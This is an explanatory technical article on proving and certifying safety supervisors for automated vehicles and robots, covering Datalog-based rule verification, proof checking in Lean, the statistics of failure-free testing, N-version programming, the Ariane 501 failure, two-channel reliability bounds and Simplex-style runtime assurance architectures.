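In 2021, Bromberger and colleagues proved that the engine's control unit computes values for all possible sensor readings and that certain injection timings never occur. Their model adjusts the basic timings for the temperature of the incoming air, but it leaves out the knock sensor, which detects fuel that ignites at the wrong moment, so the proofs don't cover the corrections an engine makes in response to knocking. The 2022 model added rules that protect the gearbox.

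The 2021 experiments used 16 problems from the two case studies. The hammer, combined with a Datalog engine called VLog, solved them all, the slowest in 22.6 seconds. Two widely used general-purpose solvers for logic with arithmetic, z3 and cvc4, each ran out of time on nine of the same problems, with a limit of 40 minutes per problem.

In 2022, Bromberger and colleagues extended the set to 27 problems and again solved them all, the slowest in 50.1 seconds. The eight older lane-change problems, which covered particular traffic situations, each took less than a tenth of a second. Eight new ones covered all potential inputs and took between 32 and 49 seconds each.

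Of the 27 problems, the solvers z3 and cvc4 solved the same eight of the 12 true claims and none of the 15 false ones. They handle statements about all numbers by trying particular ones. This can lead to a proof, but a long search that fails doesn't show that no proof exists. The hammer has a finite list of points to check, so it can finish and answer "false". For designers looking for bugs, this ability matters more than proving true claims, because if the claim "the supervisor proves or disproves every suggestion" is false, the rules are incomplete.

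The improved choice of test points sped up the universal problems most. In one engine problem, the largest set of test points shrank from 628 to 96, and the written-out claim shrank from 415,296 parts to 3,900. The solution time fell from 31.9 seconds to 0.1 seconds. The existential problems had no major speedup because the hammer doesn't have to write out an existential claim point by point.

Much of the remaining time went into deriving facts that the proofs didn't need. Vampire, a general theorem prover, solved seven of the eight new lane-change problems in under three seconds each when the researchers gave it the hammer's output. But it took 39 minutes on the eighth, which VLog had solved in 49 seconds, and it failed on three of the engine problems.

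The researchers wrote all the problems themselves because they found none in the public collections that fitted the hammer's restrictions. Problems from their own project are likely to favour their own tool, so the results are better evidence that the hammer suits this kind of supervisor than that it beats other solvers in general.

All of these figures are for proofs that designers run before the car drives. On the road, the supervisor only has to apply its rules to one set of facts, which is a much smaller task than proving something about every possible set. The older lane-change problems are closest to that task, and their times of under a tenth of a second are encouraging. However, those times come from a desktop processor, and an average or typical time does not guarantee that the supervisor will always answer within its decision period.

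### Three bugs in a prototype

Bromberger and colleagues name three bugs that their software found in the prototype of the lane-change supervisor:

- For some inputs, the supervisor returned no result.
- It declared some actions both safe and unsafe.
- It declared some actions safe that would lead to a collision.

The paper doesn't include the faulty rules, but invented rules for the gap in front of a car show how easily such bugs can arise. Suppose the car is travelling at speed 5 and covers 4 units in the next period as it slows down. One rule proves that a lane change is safe and another proves that it isn't, and the designer has to choose a gap limit for each.

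| Proves the action safe if | Disproves it if | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| the gap is more than 4 | the gap is less than 4 | no result for a gap of exactly 4 |
| the gap is at least 3 | the gap is less than 4 | both results for gaps from 3 to below 4 |
| the gap is at least 2 | the gap is less than 2 | one result for every gap, but 2 is too short |

In the first two rows, the rules give either no result or two conflicting ones, and the software can detect this without any information about how cars move. The effect on the car depends on what the program does next. If the supervisor carries out every action it hasn't disproved, the car changes lane when there is no result. If the supervisor stops at the first result it finds, the order of the rules determines what the car does when there are two.

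The rules in the third row produce no missing or contradictory results, so software that checked only for those would miss the bug. To detect it, the designers must also describe where the vehicles will be after the action and what counts as a collision. The software can then look for an action that the supervisor classifies as safe but that is unsafe according to this description. If the designers make the same mistake in the description as in the rules, the software will still miss the bug.

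### What "fully verified" covers

When Bromberger and colleagues call the corrected supervisor fully verified, they mean that, for every input the model allows, its rules have the properties they checked. This is a strong result for a program that chooses a car's manoeuvres, and no amount of road testing could establish it.

The proof also covers more of the finished system than many software proofs do, because a reasoner such as the group's own SPASS-SPL can both verify the rules and run them in operation. The developers therefore don't have to translate the verified rules into separate driving code, which could introduce errors.

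The supervisor still can't detect false measurements. The proof doesn't cover perception, so the variants and their developers have to handle all of it, including deciding how cautious the measurements should be.

The proof also doesn't show that the designers chose the right properties and distances. In the engine example, the claim only requires the unit to compute a timing, and the helper rule discards its value. If someone had typed 60° instead of 16° in the second row, the unit would still compute a value for every speed, and the proof would still succeed. The designers would need a second claim to catch the error, for instance that the timing never exceeds some limit.

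If the braking distance was measured on a dry road, the software can prove that the supervisor always respects it, but not that it is long enough in the rain.

The phrase "all potential inputs" also needs care. In the 2022 lane-change problems, no quantity had more than nine test points, so if a rule compares a speed with a gap, at least one of the two can take no more than nine values. A real car has to convert its measurements into values of this kind, rounding in the safe direction. For the gap in front, this means rounding the car's own speed up. Rounding to the nearest value could make the car look slower than it is, and the proof of the rules would not cover that error.

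Finally, the logic doesn't represent how long a computation takes, so a proof that the supervisor produces a result for every input doesn't show that the result arrives before the car has covered the gap. Engineers would have to establish a maximum running time separately for the car's computer. Most of the claims described here also concern a single decision, so they don't show that the car will stay in recoverable states.

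### Checking the software that does the checking

The result also depends on the hammer and the Datalog engine working correctly. Datalog itself is simple, but modern engines use complicated optimisations to run fast, and researchers have repeatedly found bugs in them. In *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues propose leaving the fast, complicated engine as it is, requiring it to supply a proof with each result, and checking that proof with a small program. This approach resembles the supervisor's own design. Markus Krötzsch, who worked on both versions of the hammer, is also a co-author.

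The proof of a fact is a tree with the fact at the top and, just below it, the facts it follows from. In the engine example, the timing for speed 2000 has four facts below it: the speed, the row of the table and two comparisons. The checker confirms that each step matches one of the rules and that the facts at the bottom were among the inputs. The researchers wrote the checker in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and proved that the checker accepts a tree exactly when the tree is a valid proof.

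Trees can become very large when a proof uses the same intermediate result many times, because the tree repeats the whole argument for that result each time. Tantow and colleagues therefore also accept graphs, which contain each intermediate result only once. In an example built to show the difference, the tree was 313 megabytes and took 16 seconds to check, while the graph was 16 kilobytes and took less than a tenth of a second. In a realistic task based on a large collection of medical terms, an engine derived more than 1.8 million facts in 7.8 seconds, and the checker confirmed a random sample of 1,000 conclusions in less than half a second.

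A tree can show that the engine was right to derive a fact, so it can confirm that the supervisor produces a result at every test point. Safety claims are often harder to check because they are about something never happening, such as the supervisor declaring an action both safe and unsafe. An engine supports such a claim by failing to derive a fact, and there is no tree for a fact it didn't derive. The checker must instead confirm that the engine's final list of facts is complete, meaning that no rule could add to it. The Lean program can do this too, but its developers describe this part as a first version without the optimisations that large problems need.

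The checker covers only plain Datalog. Its developers leave negation and data types such as numbers to future work. *The Chase in Lean* (Gerlach, 2026) describes a Lean library for existential rules, a more expressive language whose rules can conclude that some further object must exist. The library is meant to help researchers verify results about such rules, where intuition can mislead them.

Neither project checks the hammer's translation from arithmetic to Datalog. Suppose a bug made the hammer omit the test point 2000 in the engine example with the faulty lower bound. The Datalog engine would correctly derive a result for each remaining point, and the Lean checker would correctly accept the proof, even though the original rules compute no timing at 2000. In 2022, Bromberger and colleagues wrote that they wanted SPASS-SPL to eventually supply explications that prove its own translations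 correct, much as the supervisor already requires of the driving programs.

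## What agreement between variants proves

The proofs described so far cover the supervisor's rules, not the driving programs. An updated variant therefore remains uncertified however well it drives, and the old program has to keep running beside it. Bromberger and colleagues suggest that developers can certify the new variant as safe, and stop running the old one, if the two run in parallel for a "long-enough period" without a discrepancy. They don't specify how long that period should be.

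### Continuous certification

The suggestion comes from a 2020 proposal for continuous certification, in which developers certify software using evidence they collect while it runs. The new variant takes over gradually as evidence builds up that it behaves correctly.

When the variants contradict each other, the supervisor first tries to identify the faulty component from each component's past behavior. For example, if one camera has often disagreed with every other sensor in heavy rain, it is the likely source of a new contradiction in heavy rain.

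If the record doesn't settle the matter, the supervisor can start a micro-experiment, a small action chosen to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the certified variant's camera reports a vehicle alongside in the left lane, and the updated variant's lidar reports nothing there. The supervisor could have the car slow down slightly. A real vehicle would pull ahead, but if the camera had mistaken the car's own shadow for a vehicle, the shadow would stay alongside. The supervisor also has to check that slowing down is safe.

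When two versions disagree, developers need to know which one is wrong, because updates are meant to change what a program does. A version that fixes a bug will disagree with the old version whenever the bug has an effect. If developers allowed no discrepancies, they could certify only updates whose fixes had no effect during the trial. A more useful rule would count only the discrepancies in which the new version was wrong and those nobody could resolve.

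### How long is long enough

Suppose a program fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without failing is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The usual 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, developers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. The same formula works for n hours of operation without a failure, if failures are independent and equally likely in every hour.

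| Failure rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | One car driving nonstop | A million cars driving an hour a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3 days |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 30 days |
| 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 years | 300 days |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 8 years |

The last row is the standard that commercial aviation applies to its most dangerous failures. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish such rates for life-critical software, because it would take far too much testing.

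A large fleet collects the required hours faster, but every car has to run the same version throughout. Each update restarts the count because it may have added a fault. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence software, uses weekly updates as its benchmark. In a week, the fleet in the table would collect 7 million hours, enough to show a rate below one failure per 2.3 million hours, but the aviation standard is more than 400 times stricter.

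The 95% also applies to each trial separately. If a company tests twenty updates that all fail at exactly the rate it wants to rule out, on average one of them will finish its trial without a failure and pass.

A supervisor's decisions are not independent trials, so counting each one as a trial would understate the wait. At five decisions per second, a single car would make 18,000 an hour and reach 3 billion in about 19 years of driving. But two frames a fifth of a second apart show almost the same traffic, and a program that handles one correctly will nearly always handle the other. An hour on an empty motorway might amount to one trial.

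Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that successive radar scans are mostly identical. If the program runs once per second and something unusual happens every ten minutes, a million unusual events take about twenty years, during which the program runs 600 million times. Even separate cars don't provide fully independent trials. A fleet that gets a new version in May may have driven tens of millions of hours by August without encountering snow.

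A further problem, specific to continuous certification, is that the supervisor counts disagreements between the programs rather than the failures the formula requires. When the new program makes a mistake, the old program either does something different, which the supervisor can detect, or makes the same mistake. The new program's failure rate is therefore at most the disagreement rate plus the old program's failure rate, q. After n hours without disagreement, this gives a bound of about 3/n + q.

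Suppose the old program fails once in 10 million hours and the two programs agree for 30 million hours. The new program then fails less than about twice in 10 million hours. Further agreement can bring this bound closer to once in 10 million hours, but not below it. Long agreement can therefore show that the new program is nearly as safe as the old one. To show that it is safer, developers need cases where the programs differed and some other way of knowing which was right.

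### Whether separately written programs fail separately

The bound may be far too pessimistic in practice, because the old and new programs may rarely make the same mistake. Engineers have relied on this hope for about fifty years, in two main designs.

The computer scientist Brian Randell described recovery blocks in 1975. A recovery block contains an acceptance test and several alternates, which are different programs for the same task. The computer saves its current state and runs the first alternate. If the result fails the test, the computer restores the saved state and tries the next alternate, and so on until a result passes or no alternates are left. The lane-change supervisor tries its variants in much the same way, but it has to apply its test before the car moves, because the car can't undo a lane change.

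In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write N programs from the same specification. All of them run on the same input, and a voter selects the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two will fail on about three inputs in a million.

With two programs there is no majority, so a disagreement shows only that at least one is wrong. Designers can still make the system stop when the programs disagree. Cross-checks between complete driving systems rely on the same idea. Knight and Leveson give two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

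Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing it with each other. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier study.

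The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the tests. But they failed together far too often:

| Programs failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 tests.

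Many of the shared failures came from errors in reasoning. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing tends to remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

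The published counts also show that comparing two programs' outputs would have worked well for such a simple check. Averaged over all pairs, the second program failed on just under 2% of the tests that the first one failed, so the comparison would have exposed at least 98% of the first program's failures.

For some pairs, though, the comparison would have been nearly worthless. Program 7, from Virginia, failed 71 tests, and program 12, from California, failed the same 71 and 356 others. Suppose program 12 had been the certified variant and program 7 its update. The two would have disagreed on the 356 tests that only program 12 failed. On the 71 tests that both failed, they would have disagreed only if their wrong answers differed. Developers who investigated the 356 disagreements would have found the update right each time, and might well have concluded that it had no faults.

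Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misstating what the researchers did and found. One possible objection is that students are not professional programmers, but Knight and Leveson note in their original paper that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Another possible objection is that the programs had at most about a thousand lines, so the experiment can't show how faults in the connections between large components would behave.

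Knight and Leveson's published counts suggest that running several versions still helps, and they didn't claim otherwise. A vote among three of the 27 programs, picked at random, would have failed about 37 times in a million tests, if we count it as failed whenever at least two of the three programs failed. An average single program failed about 700 times in a million. Voting would have reduced failures by a factor of 19, compared with more than 600 if the programs had failed independently. A designer who assumed independence would have made the system safer by adding two more programs, but would have greatly overestimated how safe it was.

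Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, also read the evidence as showing that diversity helps on average. They add that a certifier has to judge one particular system and can infer very little about it from an average.

The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. However, versions from the same model may well share more mistakes than the 27 students' versions did, so anyone who relies on them should first repeat Knight and Leveson's measurement.

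### Identical backups: Ariane 501

The extreme case is a backup that runs the same program. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was on standby, and their hardware and software were identical.

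The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum of 32,767. Engineers had written the program for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the number exceeded that limit. The overflow shut down the standby unit and then, within 72 milliseconds, the active one, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The main computer then treated the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

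Both units were physically healthy when they shut down, as their specification required after any such error. The designers had random hardware faults in mind, and shutting down is sensible for those because two units seldom break at the same moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this reasoning doesn't automatically apply to software, where redundancy helps only to the extent that design faults cause independent failures. Two copies of one program have the same design faults, so the failures those faults cause aren't independent.

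The accident also shows that a good record proves little when conditions change. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, and partly to avoid changing a proven program, the project kept a function that Ariane 5 didn't need after lift-off. That function contained the conversion that caused the failure. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory, although a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. Ariane 4's flights were trials under different conditions, so more of them would not have tightened the 3/n bound for Ariane 5.

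The inquiry board recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. It also wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimate instead of sending nothing, according to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*.

### Pairing a complex program with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby propose pairing a complex program with a different kind of second channel, one so simple that it may contain no dangerous faults. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail in no more than one in 1,000 emergencies. Either this system or a much simpler, hard-wired one could shut down the reactor.

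To see why simplicity matters, suppose that 1% of situations are hard for two ordinary programs, and that each program fails in a tenth of those and never in the rest. Each then fails in one situation out of 1,000. If their failures were independent across all situations, both would fail in one situation in a million. But both can fail only in the same 1%, so even if their failures within that 1% are independent, both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of situations, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

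Now replace the second program with a channel that is either perfect, meaning it never fails in a way that matters for safety, or imperfect. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The probability of a system failure in a given emergency is then at most

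p(A fails) × p(B is imperfect).

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is perfect doesn't change from one emergency to the next. A hard situation makes A more likely to fail, but it can't put a fault into B. If A fails in one emergency out of 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the product is one in 100,000.

The assessors don't know these two probabilities exactly, and the same misunderstanding could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes of failure common to both:

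C + (1 − C) × P(A) × P(B).

With C at one in 100,000, the total is about two in 100,000. If the developers then improve both channels until each probability is one in 10,000, the product falls to one in 100 million. The total falls only to just above one in 100,000, because C accounts for nearly all of it.

The formula holds only under certain conditions:

- Either channel can bring the machine to a safe state without the other's agreement.
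- The channels share very little equipment, and C covers whatever they do share.
- The developers have chosen the right safety properties for B, since perfection means only that B never violates those.
- B has never failed in its final tests. A single failure proves it imperfect, and the developers then have to replace it.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

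Littlewood and Rushby illustrate these conditions with two incidents. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks couldn't send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, much as the lane-change supervisor, with its one-way veto, can disregard an updated variant's warning.

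In May 1997 an Airbus A300 was stalling and rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. As specified, a monitor classified that roll rate as physically implausible, registered a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. The reset blanked the main instruments while the pilots were trying to regain control.

When a monitor watches a program, A, that is always running, Littlewood and Rushby use A's failure rate instead of its probability of failure. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × P, where F is A's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M covers failures of shared equipment.

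In the lane-change supervisor, the simple channel is the verified set of rules. Multiplying F by P could be justified when the updated variant is paired with these rules, but not when it is paired with the certified variant, which is a driving program with a failure rate of its own. Suppose the updated variant fails once in a million hours, which the fleet in the table could show in three days if all the assumptions held, and the rules have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Then F × P is one failure per billion hours, and continuous certification begins to look practical.

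M is the obstacle because the rules rely on the variant's own measurements, and a wrong measurement can make the variant and the rules fail together. If the lidar misjudged a gap badly enough to cause an unsafe lane change once in 100,000 hours, M would be 10,000 times as large as the product. Neither more agreement between programs that share the lidar nor further proofs about the rules would reduce M. A separate sensor for the supervisor could, as long as fog or spray didn't blind both sensors at the same time.

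### Updating cars already on the road

A supervisor inside the car can't yet legally certify new software. Before a manufacturer can sell a new model, an authority has to grant type approval, which confirms that the model meets the legal requirements. According to *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* (Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues, 2022), UN Regulation 156 requires a new type approval whenever a software update affects a safety criterion of the vehicle or one of its subsystems. A new program for choosing lanes would almost certainly affect such a criterion. Months of agreement with the old program could support the manufacturer's application, but the regulation, as described in the paper, leaves little room for a car to approve its own update.

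Developers already collect such evidence in shadow mode, where a new program receives a vehicle's live sensor data but can't control the vehicle. The program computes what it would have done, and the developers compare this with what happened. *MANNHEIM-AutoDevSafeOps* (Klöss, Bohara and colleagues, 2025), the final report of a three-year German research project, includes methods for testing updates this way among more than 80 technical building blocks. It reports that the project's methods shortened the time to a safe release in four industrial trials. It also describes automated safety evidence as a decisive step towards continuous certification, which implies that carmakers don't yet have continuous certification.

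Shadow mode is safer than letting the new program drive, but it doesn't show how the new program would handle situations its own driving would create. Suppose the new program brakes a second later than the old one. The old program is in control and brakes first, so the car never reaches the situation in which the new program's delay would matter. The log shows a one-second disagreement and no danger. The lane-change supervisor has the opposite limitation, because the updated variant usually drives and the certified one only evaluates situations that the updated one has created. A cautious developer could start with shadow mode and then let the new program drive under supervision.

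Developers also must keep the evidence current as the software changes. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* recommends the Evidential Tool Bus, a system that produces a new, timestamped safety record with every patch, so an authority can follow what changed and why. The white paper rates its readiness at level 5 to 6 on the usual nine-level scale, which means developers have tried it under realistic conditions but not yet in routine service.

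## Handing control to a certified controller

Until developers can certify an update, the old certified program must be ready to take over. The lane-change supervisor uses its certified variant only after rejecting the updated variant's suggestions. By then the car may already be in a situation from which no program can recover, like the car in the toy example that reached speed 5 with a gap of 8. The Simplex architecture hands over control earlier, while the certified program can still recover.

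Barron Associates, an engineering firm that later extended the design, credits it to Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe three parts:

- The advanced controller normally runs the machine. Its designers aim for performance, such as speed or fuel economy, and nobody has proved it safe.
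- The baseline controller performs less well, but engineers have certified in advance that it keeps the machine within a safe region.
- The decision module, also certified in advance, monitors the machine and switches to the baseline if the machine could otherwise leave that region before the next check.

Simplex's advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module correspond to the updated variant, the certified variant and the supervisor, respectively. Simplex has no separate emergency action, so the proof for the baseline controller must cover every state in which that controller might take over.

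### Which states the baseline can recover

The decision module needs a quick test of whether the baseline could still recover the machine. Engineers often build this test from a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state a number that falls whenever the baseline is in control, until the machine comes to rest at its target. Friction steadily reduces the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl in the same way.

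All states with the same number form a level set, like a contour line on a map. While the baseline controller is running, the number can only fall, so the machine can't cross the contour outwards. If every state inside the contour obeys the safety rules, the baseline controller can recover the machine from any of them.

Hobbs and colleagues give an example with a position x and a speed v that must both stay between −1 and 1. The baseline applies an acceleration of −x − v, which pushes the machine back towards the centre and slows it down. The Lyapunov function is

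V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v².

Under the baseline controller, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The contour V = 1 lies entirely within the permitted range, so the decision module can use it as the boundary.

| Position | Speed | V | What the baseline would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | recover, as the proof guarantees |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.05 | recover after reaching position 0.92 |
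| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.03 | overshoot to position 1.15 |

In the last row, the machine hasn't broken a rule yet, but the baseline can no longer prevent it from doing so. In the middle row, the baseline would recover easily, but the decision module still takes control away because the state is outside the contour. Much of the later work on Simplex aims to reduce these needless takeovers.

When engineers can't compute a large enough region in advance, the decision module can simulate the baseline during operation, starting from the state the proposed action would lead to. It allows the action if the simulated machine obeys every rule and ends in a small region engineers have already proved safe, such as a standstill. This needs more onboard computing power, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

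### How close a car may get

A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows how the rule depends on the decision period. The car travels at speed v and can brake at rate b, and the decision module checks it every T seconds. The module's only information about the advanced controller is that it can't make the car accelerate faster than a.

Before the next check, the car could travel vT + aT²/2 and reach a speed of v + aT. The baseline would then need (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop. The advanced controller may therefore keep control only if

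vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ gap.

For a car that is travelling at 20 metres per second, can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, the three terms are 2.00, 0.01 and 34.00 metres, so the gap must be about 36.0 metres. A car that braked immediately would need only 33.3 metres, so waiting for the next check adds 2.7 metres.

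The rule has the same purpose as the contour. Full braking doesn't change the difference between the gap and the stopping distance, so a car that has room to stop still has room as it brakes.

| Decision period | Required gap if the car might accelerate | Required gap if it holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 36.0 m | 35.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 47.0 m | 43.3 m |
| 1 second | 61.3 m | 53.3 m |

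The last column applies to a supervisor that checks the actual proposed action, as the lane-change supervisor does. Assuming the worst about the advanced controller requires less than one extra metre when checks are frequent, but 8 extra metres with one check per second.

An error in the assumed braking would be much more serious. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, a handover at 36.0 metres ends in a collision at about 10.6 metres per second. The designers have to either assume the weakest braking the car will ever have, which would raise the required gap to 53.0 metres, or give the decision module a reliable measurement of the road's grip.

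A formal proof can reveal overlooked limits on the decision period, which is the time between checks. When Slagel and colleagues verified their drone-following system, they could prove it safe only if this period was no longer than the time the follower needs to brake from its maximum speed to its minimum.

### When control may return

Early descriptions of Simplex concentrate on taking control away from the advanced controller. If a machine never returns control to the advanced controller, it soon performs no better than its baseline. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots with a rule for switching in both directions.

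SOTER's decision module hands control to the safe controller if the advanced controller could take the robot out of the safe set within two decision periods. It looks two periods ahead because it won't check again until one period has passed, and the safe controller then needs time to act. The module returns control only when the robot is in a smaller set inside the safe one. From anywhere in this inner set, the robot must stay in the safe set for two periods whatever the advanced controller does. The designers must also show that the safe controller always eventually brings the robot into the inner set.

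For the car above, the two-period rule raises the required gap from 36.0 to 38.7 metres when the safe set is the set of recoverable states. If the gap is 38 metres, the baseline takes over and brakes. In less than half a second, the car slows to about 17 metres per second, and the rule would allow the advanced controller to resume. If that controller then held the speed constant, the baseline would take over again at the next check. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out equipment and is unpleasant for passengers. A designer can prevent it by making the inner set smaller, for example by requiring another 5 metres before the advanced controller resumes.

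Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone patrolling a simulated city. They assumed that there was no wind, that the obstacles didn't move, and that the drone had a map of them and accurate information about its position. The advanced controller, taken from a widely used open-source autopilot, was fast but sometimes overshot its turns and hit obstacles. On a test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone and 24 seconds with the safe one alone. With both, it took 14 seconds and avoided the collisions.

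In a longer test, the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 simulated hours. The advanced controller flew the drone more than 96% of the time. Safe controllers took over 109 times, each time preventing a possible failure, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In each crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer hadn't run the safe controller in time. If the 109 successful takeovers don't include the crashes, the fallback worked in about three-quarters of the emergencies.

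The safety theorem assumes that every program runs on schedule, so the crashes don't contradict it. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent the crashes. Their study shows that ordinary scheduling delays can crash a drone every three hours even when the switching rule has been proved correct.

SOTER can also protect several parts of a robot separately. Another decision module monitored the drone's battery. It switched to a safe controller, which landed the drone, when the remaining charge might otherwise become too low for a landing. The module allowed the mission to resume only when the battery was more than 85% charged. The large difference between the two thresholds prevents the module from switching rapidly back and forth between controllers.

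### Replacing the proof with a stored plan

Proving the baseline correct is often the hardest part of a Simplex design. If a machine's equations of motion and safety limits are linear, engineers can compute a baseline and a switching rule together. No equally direct method exists for nonlinear machines, which include most vehicles. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove the baseline correct in advance by checking each of its plans during operation.

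At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller extends it into a sequence that starts with that command and is intended to leave the machine permanently safe. For example, a car could stop at the roadside, or a group of aircraft could fly away from each other. The decision module simulates the sequence and, if it is safe, stores it in place of the previous one. Either way, the module then carries out the next command from the stored sequence.

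The safety proof is short. The module starts with a safe sequence, such as "stay where you are" for robots at rest, and replaces it only with another safe sequence. It therefore always has a safe sequence to follow, even if both controllers are wrong. If a controller crashes or a check takes too long, the machine continues with the stored sequence.

In the braking example, the sequence could be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a standstill. With a gap of 36.5 metres, this sequence passes the check, and the car accelerates to 20.2 metres per second, which leaves a gap of 34.5 metres. Another such sequence would need 36.7 metres, so the module rejects it and carries out the rest of the previous one, which is to brake.

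This example gives the same result as the braking formula, but the stored plan doesn't have to be a braking plan. A neural network could generate a plan to swerve around the obstacle, and the module could accept it even if nobody has proved anything about the network. A bad baseline can't make the machine unsafe, but the module will reject more of the advanced controller's commands because it receives fewer usable plans.

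Mehmood and colleagues simulated twelve robots that started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The researchers made the controllers unreliable by cutting their calculations short. The decision module rejected ten proposals, and all twelve robots reached their targets. The smallest distance between two robots was 1.724, just above the permitted minimum of 1.7.

The second study used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline consisted of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones, which researchers had mostly analysed for encounters between two aircraft. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet.

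| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both Black-Box Simplex and the networks alone were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours. Black-Box Simplex intervened only as far as the separation rule required. With fifteen aircraft, the flight paths resembled a roundabout, a pattern nobody had programmed.

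These results depend on an accurate model and on a single decision module that checks the plans of all the aircraft together. Computing time could also be a problem, because the system makes a new decision every two seconds. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating a minute of flight for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds. The aircraft would remain safe because the module would fall back on its stored plan, but they might follow that plan for most of the flight. A practical version would need faster code or several processors.

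### Several certified controllers

Storing plans means the decision module has to do more computation while the machine is moving. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do most of the computation in advance and use several certified controllers instead of one.

Their example is a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. Whether a controller can bring the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends. A single safe region for all bends is small because it has to allow for both sharp left and sharp right turns. So the researchers divide the possible bends into narrow ranges and compute a separate safe region for each range and controller. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop.

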